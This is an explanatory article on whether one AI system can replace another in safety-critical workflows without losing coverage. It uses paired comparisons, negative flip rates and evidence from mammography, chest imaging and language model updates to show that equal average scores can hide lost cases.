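# Whether one AI system can replace another in safety-critical workflows without loss of coverage

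## What does it mean to replace one AI system with another without losing coverage?

Organisations that rely on an AI system sometimes have to take it out of service and give its task to another. Picture a hospital with software that reads chest X-rays and flags those that seem to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. The vendor withdraws the product and the hospital installs a competitor's. Going by the brochures, the two are about equally good. What the hospital needs to know is narrower than that: does the new system catch the collapsed lungs that the old one caught? (This hospital and all its numbers are fiction.)

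Organizations replace AI systems for ordinary reasons. Vendors retire models on a schedule or leave the business. Ridley's *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector* reports that the drug company Bayer did the latter with its radiology AI platforms in 2025. Engineers also upgrade to newer versions, courts and regulators order products out of use, and sometimes a rival product is cheaper.

The workflow is every step from the arrival of a case to somebody acting on it. Here a technician takes the X-ray, the software gives it a score, a high score moves the image up the queue, a radiologist reads it and a doctor treats the patient. A workflow is safety-critical when a failure in it can hurt someone. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems in much the same way, by the harm that their failure can do to users, the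 public or the environment. Its examples include reactor shutdown, train braking and diagnostic imaging. The old X-ray software also missed some cases, and the report notes that no system is free of risk. It defines "safe" as below the level of risk that society tolerates in the setting at hand.

Coverage is the set of cases in the workflow that a system handles acceptably, by a criterion stated in advance. A hospital's criterion might be that the system flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray within five minutes and doesn't flag a healthy chest. The choice of criterion can decide the result. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 prompts that test how exactly a language model follows instructions. The successor did 3.9 percentage points worse under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points worse under a looser scoring of the same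 answers that forgives small differences of format. The strict figure is the relevant one if another program has to parse the answers, while the loose one is probably more relevant if a person reads them.

### Counting lost cases

A system's coverage is the set of cases it handles, so comparing the coverage of two systems requires a paired comparison, in which both are run on the same cases and the evaluator records which of them handled each one. For any given case, either both systems handled it, only the current system did, only the replacement did, or neither did.

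| | New system handles it | New system misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system handles it** | Both handle it | Lost case |
| **Old system misses it** | Gained case | Shared miss |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an Amazon paper on updating image classifiers, calls a lost case a negative flip and a gained case a positive flip.

Now suppose the hospital runs both systems on 100 archived X-rays of patients who turned out to have a collapsed lung.

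| | New system flags | New system misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old system flags** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Old system misses** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two triage systems each flag 80 of the same 100 urgent patients, but the new system misses 15 whom the old one would have moved up the queue. The totals match because the new system also flags 15 patients the old one missed. The difference between the totals is the number of cases gained minus the number lost, so equal totals are compatible with any loss from zero to 20 cases. A loss of 15 would not be unusual. If the two systems' misses were unrelated, we would expect the new system to miss a fifth of the 80 cases the old one caught, which is 16. The overlap between real systems has to be measured.

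Papers calculate the loss rate with two different denominators but call both results the "negative flip rate". Yan and colleagues divide the number of lost cases by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the cases that the old system handled. If the old system handled 80 of 100 cases and the new one loses 15 of those, the rate is 15% by the first definition and 18.75% by the second. For safety purposes, the second seems harder to make misleadingly low, because adding test cases that the old system never handled lowers only the first rate, and no patient is better off.

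Filling in the table also requires knowing the correct answer for every case. Without it, one can only count how often the two systems agree, and they can agree when both are wrong. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example with 220 people. A new test and an existing one agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. Of the 51 people who have the condition, both tests catch 39, only the new test catches 5, only the existing test catches 1, and both miss 6. If the new test replaced the existing one, there would be five gained cases, one lost case and six shared misses.

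The FDA's numbers help explain some statistical terms that are common in this subject. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. The new test flagged 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 168 of 169, or 99.4%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, computed so that over many repeated studies 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The interval for the sensitivity above is 74.3% to 93.2%, which is wide because only 51 people had the condition. A threshold is the score above which a system raises an alarm.

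Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and costs specificity. So the hospital can usually win back some of its 15 lost cases by turning the new system's threshold down, and it pays for them in false alarms. For that reason it needs a second paired table, for healthy patients, in which a lost case is a false alarm that the old system did not raise. (In the FDA's example this second table has no lost cases at all. The new test wrongly flags one healthy person, and the existing test had wrongly flagged the same one.)

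### Three standards that people mix up

When someone says that a replacement is "as good as" the old system, they may mean any of these:

1. It is no worse on average. Over all the cases together, the new system handles at least as many as the old one.
2. It is no worse in any stratum. A stratum is a defined group of cases, such as one type of scanner or one age group, and the new system holds its own in each.
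3. It loses no case. Whatever the old system handled, the new one handles too.

The hospital's 100 X-rays can pass the average standard and fail both of the others. Split them by the machine that took the picture:

| Stratum | Cases | Old system flags | New system flags | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray room | 70 | 54 | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Portable bedside machine | 30 | 26 | 18 | 11 | 3 |
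| All | 100 | 80 | 80 | 15 | 15 |

The overall totals are equal, but the count among bedside images falls from 26 to 18, and these images tend to come from patients who are too ill to move. If losses and gains had instead balanced within each group, with eleven of each in the X-ray room and four of each at the bedside, neither group's total would have fallen, but 15 patients would still have lost coverage.

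A system that loses no case is no worse in any stratum, however the strata are drawn, and a system that is no worse in any stratum is no worse on average. The reverse implications do not hold in general. But if each stratum holds a single case, the stratum standard becomes the no-loss standard, so much of any argument about replacement will be about where to draw the strata.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how average accuracy can mislead. A doctor works for a year with a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. She learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Errors fall from 50 to 20 per thousand patients, but they now occur where she has stopped checking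 for them. Bansal and colleagues call an update that introduces no new errors "globally compatible", which is equivalent to the no-loss standard, and they concede that it is hard to meet for every case. As a fallback, they propose a compatibility score, the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. For the hospital's 100 X-rays, the score would be 65 out of 80, or 81%.

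The no-loss standard is most useful as an instruction to list the cases that the old system caught and the new one misses, and to examine each of them, whatever pass mark one then adopts. As a pass mark itself, it would rule out the FDA's new test over one patient, and a hospital that rejected the test for that reason would go on missing the five patients whom only the new test catches. However, one lost case may do more damage than one gained case repairs, because a workflow has usually had years to adapt to the old system's misses, through second readers and habitual double-checking, and has no such safeguards for the new system's misses.

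### Where the strict standard comes from

Software engineers developed the idea of replacement without loss decades ago, while working out when one part of a program can safely replace another. According to *A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026), the computer scientist Barbara Liskov described a proper substitute in 1987 as one that offers all the behaviour of the original plus something extra. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, by Liskov and Wing, made the idea exact in 1994, and programmers know it as the Liskov substitution principle.

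Liskov and Wing begin with something that ordinary compatibility checks let through. A stack gives back the item that went in last; a queue gives back the item that went in first. Both can have a "put" operation and a "get" operation with the same names and the same kinds of data, so a check of names and data types will accept either in place of the other. A program that counts on getting the latest item back will then go wrong. Their requirement is that anything one can prove about the original from its specification must also hold for the substitute. For each operation this comes down to two rules (there are further conditions on how objects may change over time):

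- Whenever the original's precondition holds, the substitute's must hold too. The substitute may not demand more of its inputs.
- Whenever the substitute's postcondition holds, the original's must hold too. The substitute may not promise less in its outputs.

Under these rules, 32-bit integers can't replace 64-bit ones, because some calculations that work with 64-bit integers fail with 32-bit ones. A stack can replace a "bag", a container that may return any of its items, because a stack returns the most recently added item, which a bag is also allowed to do.

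For the hospital, the first rule excludes a new system that accepts only images from the X-ray room if the old one also accepted bedside images. The second rule excludes a system that flags an image without marking the suspicious spot if the old system's vendor had promised that mark. The hospital can check both rules from the documents before running any cases.

### Why nobody can check it directly

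Liskov and Wing's proofs compare two written specifications, but a learned system has no complete specification. According to the National Academies committee, a learned component is specified by its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing. Vendors typically specify a rate, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% on some population. Both of the hospital's systems meet that specification, so the new one is a perfect substitute by that standard. The hospital still loses coverage of 15 patients, because a guaranteed rate does not guarantee a correct result for any particular patient.

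A vendor's recommendation doesn't establish that a replacement preserves coverage. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, named official successors for two Llama models on its retirement list. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compares the old and recommended models' outputs on the same 50 cases and concludes that users cannot presume the two equivalent. The comparison is loose because the successors had a much larger output limit, but the presumption of equivalence had little support even before it.

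A single lost case in testing disproves the claim that the new system loses none. Testing can't prove the claim, because a system that loses no cases on 100 archived X-rays, or even on 100,000, may still lose some among the images the hospital takes next year.

Results can also vary between runs. An image classifier normally gives the same file the same score each time, but language models often answer the same question differently. This variation is harmless if the specification allows it, as with the bag, but it causes a problem when a system handles a case only some of the time. If a system succeeds on a case in 90% of runs, and we run it twice and label the first run "old" and the second "new", the table will show a lost case in 9% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.1) although nothing has changed. For a case that succeeds half the time, the figure is 25%. Such a system therefore does not strictly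 meet the no-loss standard even as a replacement for itself.

Users can't always switch the variation off, either. Many language models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose each next word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, but in practice the answers still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the word the model chooses. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero, and 1,000 identical answers after keeping the order of the additions constant. The three OpenAI models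 that Xu and Wu tested don't accept a temperature setting.

Coverage of a case can be expressed as the share of runs in which a system handles it. Xu and Wu asked each model each question 50 times and counted a question as lost only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They also cite earlier work on smaller models in which a single run per question missed 42% of the real changes and raised a false alarm on 25% of the questions where nothing had changed. Fifty runs do far better than one, but between 7.6% and 24.7% of the questions were still inconclusive, depending on the benchmark and the pair of models.

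## Do two systems with similar scores handle the same cases?

Someone choosing a replacement usually has one overall score for each system and no paired table. The two scores limit how many cases the switch can lose. These limits are sometimes tight enough to decide whether the replacement is acceptable, but rarely when the scores are similar.

### What two overall scores allow

Write p_old for the share of cases that the old system handles, and p_new for the share that the new one handles. Every lost case is one that the old system handled, so the lost share can't be larger than p_old. It is also one that the new system misses, so the lost share can't be larger than 1 − p_new. For the lower limit, recall that the lost share minus the gained share equals p_old − p_new. The gained share is never negative, so the lost share is at least p_old − p_new, or zero if the new system has the higher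 score. Put together:

max(0, p_old − p_new) ≤ lost share ≤ min(p_old, 1 − p_new)

If both of the hospital's systems flagged 99% of the collapsed lungs instead of 80%, the switch could lose at most 1% of them instead of 20%. Very high scores therefore rule out large losses, but the old system might still have caught every case that the new one misses.

If the two systems' misses were unrelated, the expected loss would be p_old × (1 − p_new), which lies between the limits. Yan and colleagues divide the actual loss by this figure and call the result the relative negative flip rate. A rate of 100% means the misses are unrelated, and a rate of zero means the new system handles every case the old one did.

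Yan and colleagues also compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Each copy got 78.3% of the test photos right, but they differed on 10.4% of the photos. If only the original copy got half of those right, replacing it with the other loses 5.2% of all photos. With these scores, the loss could be as high as 21.7%, and it would be 17.0% if the copies' misses were unrelated. The relative rate is therefore 5.2% divided by 17.0%, or about 31%. Yan and colleagues attribute the low figure to the shared training data.

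### Two versions of the same software

BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists read each one. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program, on 117,709 archived examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. The newer version did better on the usual summary measure, the AUC, which rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The AUC is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen examination with cancer above a randomly chosen one without.

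The sample included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years after a screening that had not led to a cancer diagnosis. Software can help most with these cancers, because the radiologists did not catch them. If we count a score of 10 as handling the case, the two versions look almost the same, because they handled 90 and 89 of these cancers.

| Interval cancers | Version 2.1 gives a 10 | Version 2.1 scores lower | Total |
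|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.7 gives a 10** | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| **Version 1.7 scores lower** | 23 | 87 | 110 |
| **Total** | 89 | 111 | 200 |

The update missed 24 of the 90 cancers that the old version had found, more than a quarter, even though the detection rate only fell from 45.0% to 44.5%. The size of this loss can't be inferred from the two rates, which are consistent with losing anywhere from 1 to 90 of those cancers. If the two versions' misses had been unrelated, the update would have lost about 50.

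For 20 of the 24, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal, so a score of 10 from the old version would have been the only warning. But some of those warnings were probably due to chance. Version 1.7 gave a 10 to about a tenth of all examinations, and assigning that many 10s at random would have flagged about 20 of the 200 interval cancers. Larsen and colleagues also did not check whether the software had marked the spot where the tumour later appeared.

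The update did much better on the 737 cancers that screening had detected. The number with a score of 10 rose from 642 to 689, as 58 cancers gained that score and 11 lost it. Given these totals, up to 48 could have lost it, and about 42 would have if the two versions' misses were unrelated.

The update gained about five cancers for each one it lost, but the lost ones look, if anything, more dangerous. Ten of the 11 lost cancers were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the grade with the most abnormal-looking cells, compared with 24% of all the invasive cancers in this group. Of the 45 gained cancers with a known grade, only nine were grade 3, and 23 were grade 1. The lost tumours were ordinary in size (a median of 11 mm, against 12 mm overall), and only one of the ten had reached the lymph nodes. Seven of the 11 showed up on the mammogram as a mass, and in three of the 11 both radiologists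 had at least intermediate suspicion of cancer. Ten tumours are too few to establish a pattern. Larsen and colleagues call it surprising that an updated version scored some detected cancers lower, and have no explanation.

The consequences of such a loss depend on the workflow. In the MASAI trial in Malmö, which used version 1.7, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Under that arrangement, the 11 women would have had one reader instead of two, and that reader might still have found the tumour.

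Part of the gain also came from a slightly looser standard, since version 2.1 gave 10.7% of all examinations a score of 10, compared with 10.1% for version 1.7. Of the 3,071 women in the sample whom radiologists had recalled for false alarms, version 2.1 gave 963 a score of 10, up from 774 with version 1.7.

### A program in place of a radiologist

The system being replaced can also be a person. Denmark's health authorities recommended letting AI replace the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, if studies supported it. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, tested this on 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark, using a program from Lunit. They set the program's threshold so that its sensitivity would match the first readers'. Of 2,033 cancers, the first readers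 had flagged 1,291 and the program flagged 1,292.

However, 23% of the cancers were flagged by only one of the two. Because their totals differ by one, the replacement would lose roughly 233 cancers and gain 234, and the loss is about 18% of the cancers that first readers had found. The two also tended to find different sorts of cancer. The program caught 126 interval cancers to the readers' 39. The readers did better on invasive tumours of up to 10 mm (394 to 350), and the program did better on those of 21 to 50 mm (213 to 174). *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports a similar pattern in a far smaller sample. In 26 cancers on which AI and human readers disagreed, those the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those the humans missed had a median of 21 mm.

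The Danish comparison is biased towards the radiologists. If the program flagged a woman whom they had passed as healthy, nobody examined her at the time, so a real tumour could be counted as a false alarm. This bias hides cancers that only the program caught, but it should not affect the count of lost cases, because a lost case is a cancer that a reader flagged and doctors confirmed. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found in the next screening round and in later years, sensitivity was 31.5% for the first readers and 35.9% for the program.

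*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study of women who had already had cancer in one breast, reports on 454 cancers in the other breast. Radiologists and software both found 205 of them on the mammogram, only the software found 66, and only the radiologists found 38. Both missed the remaining 145, which were found in other ways, such as by ultrasound.

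Here are the five comparisons side by side. The columns for possible losses and unrelated misses apply the formulas above to the published totals.

| Replacement | Cases | Old and new system handle | Possible losses | If misses were unrelated | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, one training run for another (Yan and colleagues) | Test photos | 78.3% and 78.3% | 0 to 21.7% | 17.0% | about 5.2% |
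| Transpara 1.7 to 2.1 (Larsen and colleagues) | 200 interval cancers | 90 and 89 | 1 to 90 | 50 | 24 |
| Transpara 1.7 to 2.1 (Larsen and colleagues) | 737 screen-detected cancers | 642 and 689 | 0 to 48 | 42 | 11 |
| First reader to Lunit program (Kühl and colleagues) | 2,033 cancers | 1,291 and 1,292 | 0 to 741 | 471 | about 233 |
| Radiologists to software (*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*) | 454 cancers | 243 and 271 | 0 to 183 | 98 | 38 |

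In all five comparisons, the actual loss is between a quarter and a half of what unrelated misses would produce, probably because cases differ in difficulty. Two systems will mostly agree on large, bright tumours, which any competent reader finds, and on tumours that don't show on the image, which no reader finds, so the losses come from the cases in between. The fictional hospital's 15 losses would be a poor result by comparison, since unrelated misses would produce 16. But five comparisons, four of them from mammography, are weak evidence for a general rule, and none of them replaces one vendor's product with another's.

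### Products from different vendors

A hospital whose vendor has withdrawn the product can't wait for the next version, and the evidence on switching vendors is less complete. For mammography, nobody seems to have published a case-by-case count for two competing products. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* comes close. It compares one vendor's results with a competitor's earlier results on a nearly identical Norwegian sample. Both systems had an AUC of 0.93, but the 10% of examinations that the competitor's system scored highest contained 45% of the interval cancers, compared with 38% for the other system. By the formula, switching from the competitor's system to the other would lose between 7% and 45% of the interval cancers, a range too wide to be much help.

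Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues (2026), in *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, ran three commercial tools on the same 740 chest CT scans from a hospital in Innsbruck to look for lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. A radiologist judged which of the detected nodules needed follow-up. The tools from Siemens, contextflow and MeVis found 375, 341 and 373 such nodules, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they missed 30, 69 and 54 nodules respectively that at least one of the others had found. Between 40% and 57% of the missed nodules had an estimated cancer risk of 10% or more. The radiologist did not match the nodules one to one across the tools, so the number that would be lost by switching from one particular tool to another is unknown. Any nodules that all three tools missed are also unknown.

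In that study, the MeVis tool rejected 42 scans that the other two tools accepted, and Jöbstl and colleagues excluded these scans to make the comparison fair. That is reasonable for comparing detection, but a hospital that switched to the MeVis tool would have no AI reading for those 42 patients. Any comparison limited to cases that both systems accept will hide this loss of coverage.

The tools also differed in the growth rates they measured after detecting a nodule. Under British guidelines, follow-up of a solid nodule can end if its volume takes more than 600 days to double, and the patient needs treatment if it doubles within 400 days. Where the tools could calculate a doubling time, the contextflow tool put 23 of 31 nodules above 600 days, while the Siemens tool put only 5 of 29 there. The nodules were not all the same ones, but the median doubling times were very far apart, at 1,106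 days for contextflow and 329 days for Siemens. Two tools can find the same nodule and still lead to different care, yet the patient counts as covered by both if "handled" means "found".

For chest X-rays, the formula sometimes gives a clear answer. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two vendors' products, A and B, on 1,707 X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara, using CT scans of the same patients as the check. The two were equally accurate on pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, but A flagged 91.3% of the patients with a visible effusion and B only 60.5%. B's accuracy matched A's because it raised fewer false alarms. After a switch from A to B, between about 31 and 40 of every 100 patients with a visible effusion would be missed by B but flagged by A. This range can be calculated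 from the two detection rates, without a paired table.

On X-rays from portable machines, B found 44.7% of the effusions, against 72.3% on ordinary films, while A stayed above 80% on both. Switching from A to B for portable films would lose detection of between 38 and 55 of every 100 effusions. Switching from B to A would lose detection in no more than 9 of every 100 patients with an effusion, but it would cause new false alarms for between 8 and 13 of every 100 patients without one.

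In the same study, switching from A to B would have lost none of the collapsed lungs that A flagged. Only 20 collapsed lungs were visible on the X-rays, of which A flagged 12 and B flagged 17. From those totals alone, the switch could have lost up to three, but the published significance test rules this out. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which two systems differ, and gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if each of those cases were a coin toss. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues report a p-value of 0.063. Five gained cases and no lost ones give 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, whereas six gained and one lost would give 0.125. So B must have flagged all 12 of A's collapsed lungs and five more. It found more by raising many more alarms. Only 4% of B's alarms for collapsed lung were correct, compared with 38% of A's, which works out to roughly 400 alarms for B and about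 30 for A.

### Negative flips in language models

Machine-learning developers encountered this problem when they updated their own models. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, by Sheng and Lu, Yuqing Xie and colleagues extended the negative-flip measure from image classifiers to language processing in 2021, and Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a way to reduce flips in large language models in 2024. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the measure to models that learn to decline questions they can't answer but may also start declining questions they used to get right.

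The choice of denominator for the negative flip rate matters most when the old system was weak. The Danish first readers found under two thirds of the cancers, so the 233 losses are 18% of the cancers they found but 11% of all the cancers.

Sheng and Lu examined five updates within families of small open models, such as from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. But on a set of 500 short programming problems, each new model failed between 17 and 40 that the old model had solved. The old model had been unsure about only some of these problems.

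### Three GPT models and 50 runs per question

Xu and Wu probably made the most careful count for commercial language models. They compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test questions: 500 from SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge, 100 from Omni-MATH, a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems, and 300 from IFBench, the instruction-following test. Each model answered every question 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers. All settings except the model name were the same.

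For each question they took the number of correct answers out of 50 from both models and applied Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models had the same success rate. A plain 5% cut-off applied to 500 questions could turn up some 25 changes by luck, so Xu and Wu used a correction that limits the expected share of false finds among the reported changes to 5%. The 20-point minimum came on top of that. As a final check they pooled the two models' 100 answers to each question, dealt them out at random into two sets of 50, and ran the whole procedure again. They did this 1,000 times, and the shuffled answers produced no reliable changes. What remained in the real data was this:

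| Switch | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably gained | Questions reliably lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
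| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has both gains and losses. Six switches raised the average score but still lost between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. A buyer who looked only at averages would have approved all six.

The losses also depend on which model is being replaced. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol lost 15 of the 100 mathematics problems, but replacing GPT-5.4 with Sol lost only 5. So GPT-5.4 was not reliably better than Sol on at least ten of those 15 problems, and a user who moved straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol would not have noticed a loss on them. An organisation that is several versions behind can't use a comparison of the two latest versions to determine its own losses.

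Averages within a subject can move against the overall average, too. From GPT-5.4 to 5.5, the SuperGPQA score rose by 2.3 points overall, while on its 57 medical questions it fell by 3.2 points. (With Sol, the medical score rose above where it had started.)

Suppose that the success rate on a question falls from 90% to 60% when one model replaces another. If we run each model once, there is a 36% chance of seeing a loss (0.9 × 0.4), a 6% chance of seeing a gain (0.1 × 0.6), and a 58% chance of seeing no change. A single run of each model would therefore usually miss a drop that any user who asked the question regularly would notice.

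Xu and Wu measured the effect by picking one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Across all nine rows of the table, these single answers showed 175 apparent losses. When all 50 answers were compared, 87 of these were reliable losses, 26 involved no meaningful change, 54 were inconclusive, and in 8 the new model was reliably better. The full comparison found 202 reliable losses in total, so the single answers missed more than half of them. At least for questions like these, about half the cases on a list of losses from one run per system would not be confirmed, and the list would be less than half complete, but it would still be useful for choosing which cases to run again.

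From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the IFBench score fell 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under loose scoring. The gap between loose and strict scores grew from 5.1 points to 9.0. On average, Sol followed the instructions about as often as GPT-5.5 but more often surrounded its answer with formatting that the strict check rejects. A few lines of cleanup code might fix many of these failures. But the 0.04-point drop is an average and, like the other averages, may hide questions gained and lost. The table doesn't show whether it does, because its shares of gained and lost questions are based on strict scoring.

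All these rates probably overstate the losses in ordinary use. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores could still rise or fall, and skipped better-known ones on which the models are nearly always right or always wrong. A workflow full of easy cases would show fewer changes. The study also covered models from only one vendor, and none of its three tests is a safety-critical task.

### Different answers and wrong answers

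Researchers can count how often two systems disagree without knowing the correct answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pairs of language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions. Even when both models scored above 60%, they gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions, depending on the pair.

A disagreement rate like this sets an upper limit on the loss rate. When two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, they are both right or both wrong, so every lost or gained case is among the disagreements. Some disagreements are neither losses nor gains, because both models can be wrong in different ways. If the two models are equally accurate, losses equal gains, so losses make up at most half of the disagreements. For the MMLU-Pro pairs with equal scores, that means at most 8% to 19% of all questions. An organisation can find its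 own upper limit by running both systems on unlabelled cases.

The evidence is mixed on whether switching to another developer's model loses more cases than moving to the same developer's next version. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), on using models to label text, reports that predictions varied substantially more between providers than within one provider. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), however, a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, though that result is based on only a handful of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across vendors, among systems that grade written work. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that newer models disagree less across providers but that a substantial gap remains.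 Whether two models share a developer is therefore a poor guide to how much their errors overlap. If errors are converging, replacements should lose fewer cases, but the cases both models miss will stay uncovered.

Two systems can also disagree without either being wrong. *Doc2CI* (2026) had language models write configuration files, which tell a server how to build and test a program, and then examined 86 cases where the models' scores were far apart. In 68 of them, the gap came from the benchmark or from how complete the output was, not from a difference in ability. In one case, two models were told to use version 22.04 of the Ubuntu operating system and wrote this in different ways, both correct.

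*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* compares Groq's Llama models with their vendor-recommended replacements on 50 cases, each requiring a decision to approve or decline. Llama 3.3 70B and one of its recommended replacements, GPT-OSS 120B from another developer, reached opposite decisions in 19 of the 50 cases (38%). Chance variation explains little of this, because each model decided each case three times and rarely contradicted itself. But the sample is small, this pairing was not part of the original design, and the two models ran under different settings. GPT-OSS 120B was instructed to reason a little and had an output limit of 900 tokens (word fragments), compared with 120 for the Llama model.

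Most of the reversals come from a difference in strictness. Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved 6, so at least 17 decisions had to change from "approve" to "decline". Eighteen did, and one changed from "decline" to "approve". This looks more like the result of a higher threshold for approval than of a completely different way of assessing the cases.

We can't tell from these counts whether the stricter model is better, because they don't include the right answer for each case. If each case has exactly one right decision, one of the two models was right in each of the 19 reversals, and the number of lost cases could be anything from 0 to 19. To find out, someone competent has to decide those 19 cases without seeing either model's decisions.

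## How can the cases a workflow must handle be mapped so that gaps show?

A paired comparison reveals lost cases only among those in the test set. If the fictional hospital's archive contained no X-rays of children, the new system could match the old one on every archived image and still fail on every X-ray of a child. The hospital can notice such a gap only by comparing the test set with a separate list of the cases the workflow must handle.

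### Where the list comes from

Part of the list can come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could hurt someone, what could cause each failure and how bad the result would be. The National Academies committee describes a promising next step, in which engineers break the operating domain, the range of conditions the system is meant to work in, into a catalogue of scenarios. For a self-driving car, these would include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto an expressway, in various kinds of weather.

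A hazard analysis can include cases that have never happened, but it depends on what a few people can think of. The committee therefore wants the people who test a system to write their data requirements separately from the people who build it. The committee regards good agreement between independent teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. When one AI system is to replace another, the items on which the teams differ are probably the most worth examining.

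The vendor's own statement of the operating domain is quicker to obtain. It might limit a driving system to motorways in daylight and good weather. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), on requirements for machine-learning systems, uses such limits to sort test failures: a failure inside the domain counts against the system, and one outside it is spurious. This can mislead in a replacement. If the hospital's staff have run the old software on children's X-rays for years, and it worked, then children are part of the hospital's coverage even if both vendors' manuals exclude them. (Whether the staff should have been doing that is a separate question.)

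Incident records are useful for judging severity because they describe harm that occurred. But people file them when the old system misses something, not when it works, so they mostly show cases that the new system might gain. They omit the old system's successes, which include any cases the new system might lose.

Those successes are in the old system's logs, if the organisation kept them. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes software projects in which engineers recorded live transactions and replayed them after changing the code.

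Logs are also the best place to find uses that nobody wrote down. Suppose the hospital's old software rejects blurred images, and the technicians rely on rejections to tell them when to retake an image. No manual mentions this, but the log contains hundreds of rejected images, each followed a few minutes later by a second image of the same patient. If the new software accepts blurred images and gives them a low score, the hospital loses a quality check that it didn't know it had. Unwritten requirements are common with AI. Lanus and Freeman point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that developers may not know in advance which conditions affect the system.

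A year's log probably won't contain a hazard that comes up once in ten years, so it can't replace the hazard analysis. New kinds of vehicle that no one has listed will also appear in what the National Academies committee calls an open world, such as a public road.

### Counting pairs

Once the hospital has its list, it can easily check single conditions, such as whether the test set contains any portable X-rays and any children. But some failures occur only when two conditions are present together. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which one or two input values were enough to trigger most software faults, and progressively fewer needed three or more. Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the possible combinations a test set contains.

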